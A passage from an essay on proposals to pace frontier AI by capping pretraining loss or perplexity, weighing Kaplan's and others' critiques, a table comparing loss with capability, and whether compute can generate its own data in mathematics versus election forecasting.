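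Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss measures a model only after its first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and developers reward it for success, which can make it far more capable without changing the loss from the first stage. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index:

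| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss nearly three years apart, as the blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, so most of OpenAI's progress over that period came after the first stage of training. The same post reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be partly an artefact of measurement.

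Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this but might miss a subtler trick. They also worry that developers would store up better algorithms under a limit and use them all at once when it ends. They still favour the limit because it would gain time. Kaplan would rather combine tests of finished models with outside auditors and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor.

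Microsoft's AI chief says that different labs' scores are not directly comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers say that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The fits by Hoffmann and Besiroglu illustrate the difficulty of comparing scores. Their irreducible losses of 1.69 and 1.82 are far above any value in OpenAI's table, mainly because the fits used ordinary web text, which is harder to predict than code.

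Capability rose a lot from GPT-4o to o3 while the ability to predict text did not improve, which weakens Benthall's argument. Benthall could answer that reinforcement learning improves a different kind of prediction, about which steps will solve a problem, by collecting new data on what works. That seems right to me, but if the system can produce that data itself by attempting tasks that a program can check, the need for data no longer limits it much.

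### Where compute can make its own data

Mathematics is the clearest case, because neither an AI nor a proof checker needs to observe anything outside the computer. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold, whom Branwen quotes, argued that computationally hard mathematics would always leave work for people. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Pachocki describes a model resolving open questions one after another, including some that former mathematicians at OpenAI had long thought about. Many theorems remain unproved, but the general hardness of mathematics did not keep AI below the level of the best mathematicians.

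These results are weak evidence of how well an AI could forecast an election. More computing can in principle find the information that settles a theorem, because it is already in the axioms, but the information that settles a close election doesn't exist until people vote. An AI could therefore become vastly better than people at mathematics and only slightly better at forecasting close elections.

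The cost of reaching a given benchmark score also falls about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). If the cost of each draw fell that fast, a forecaster with a fixed budget could cut simulation error by a factor of 3.6 every year. A lower cost for the same score puts existing abilities within more people's reach and frees money for larger experiments, but it doesn't show whether those experiments will raise the best score.
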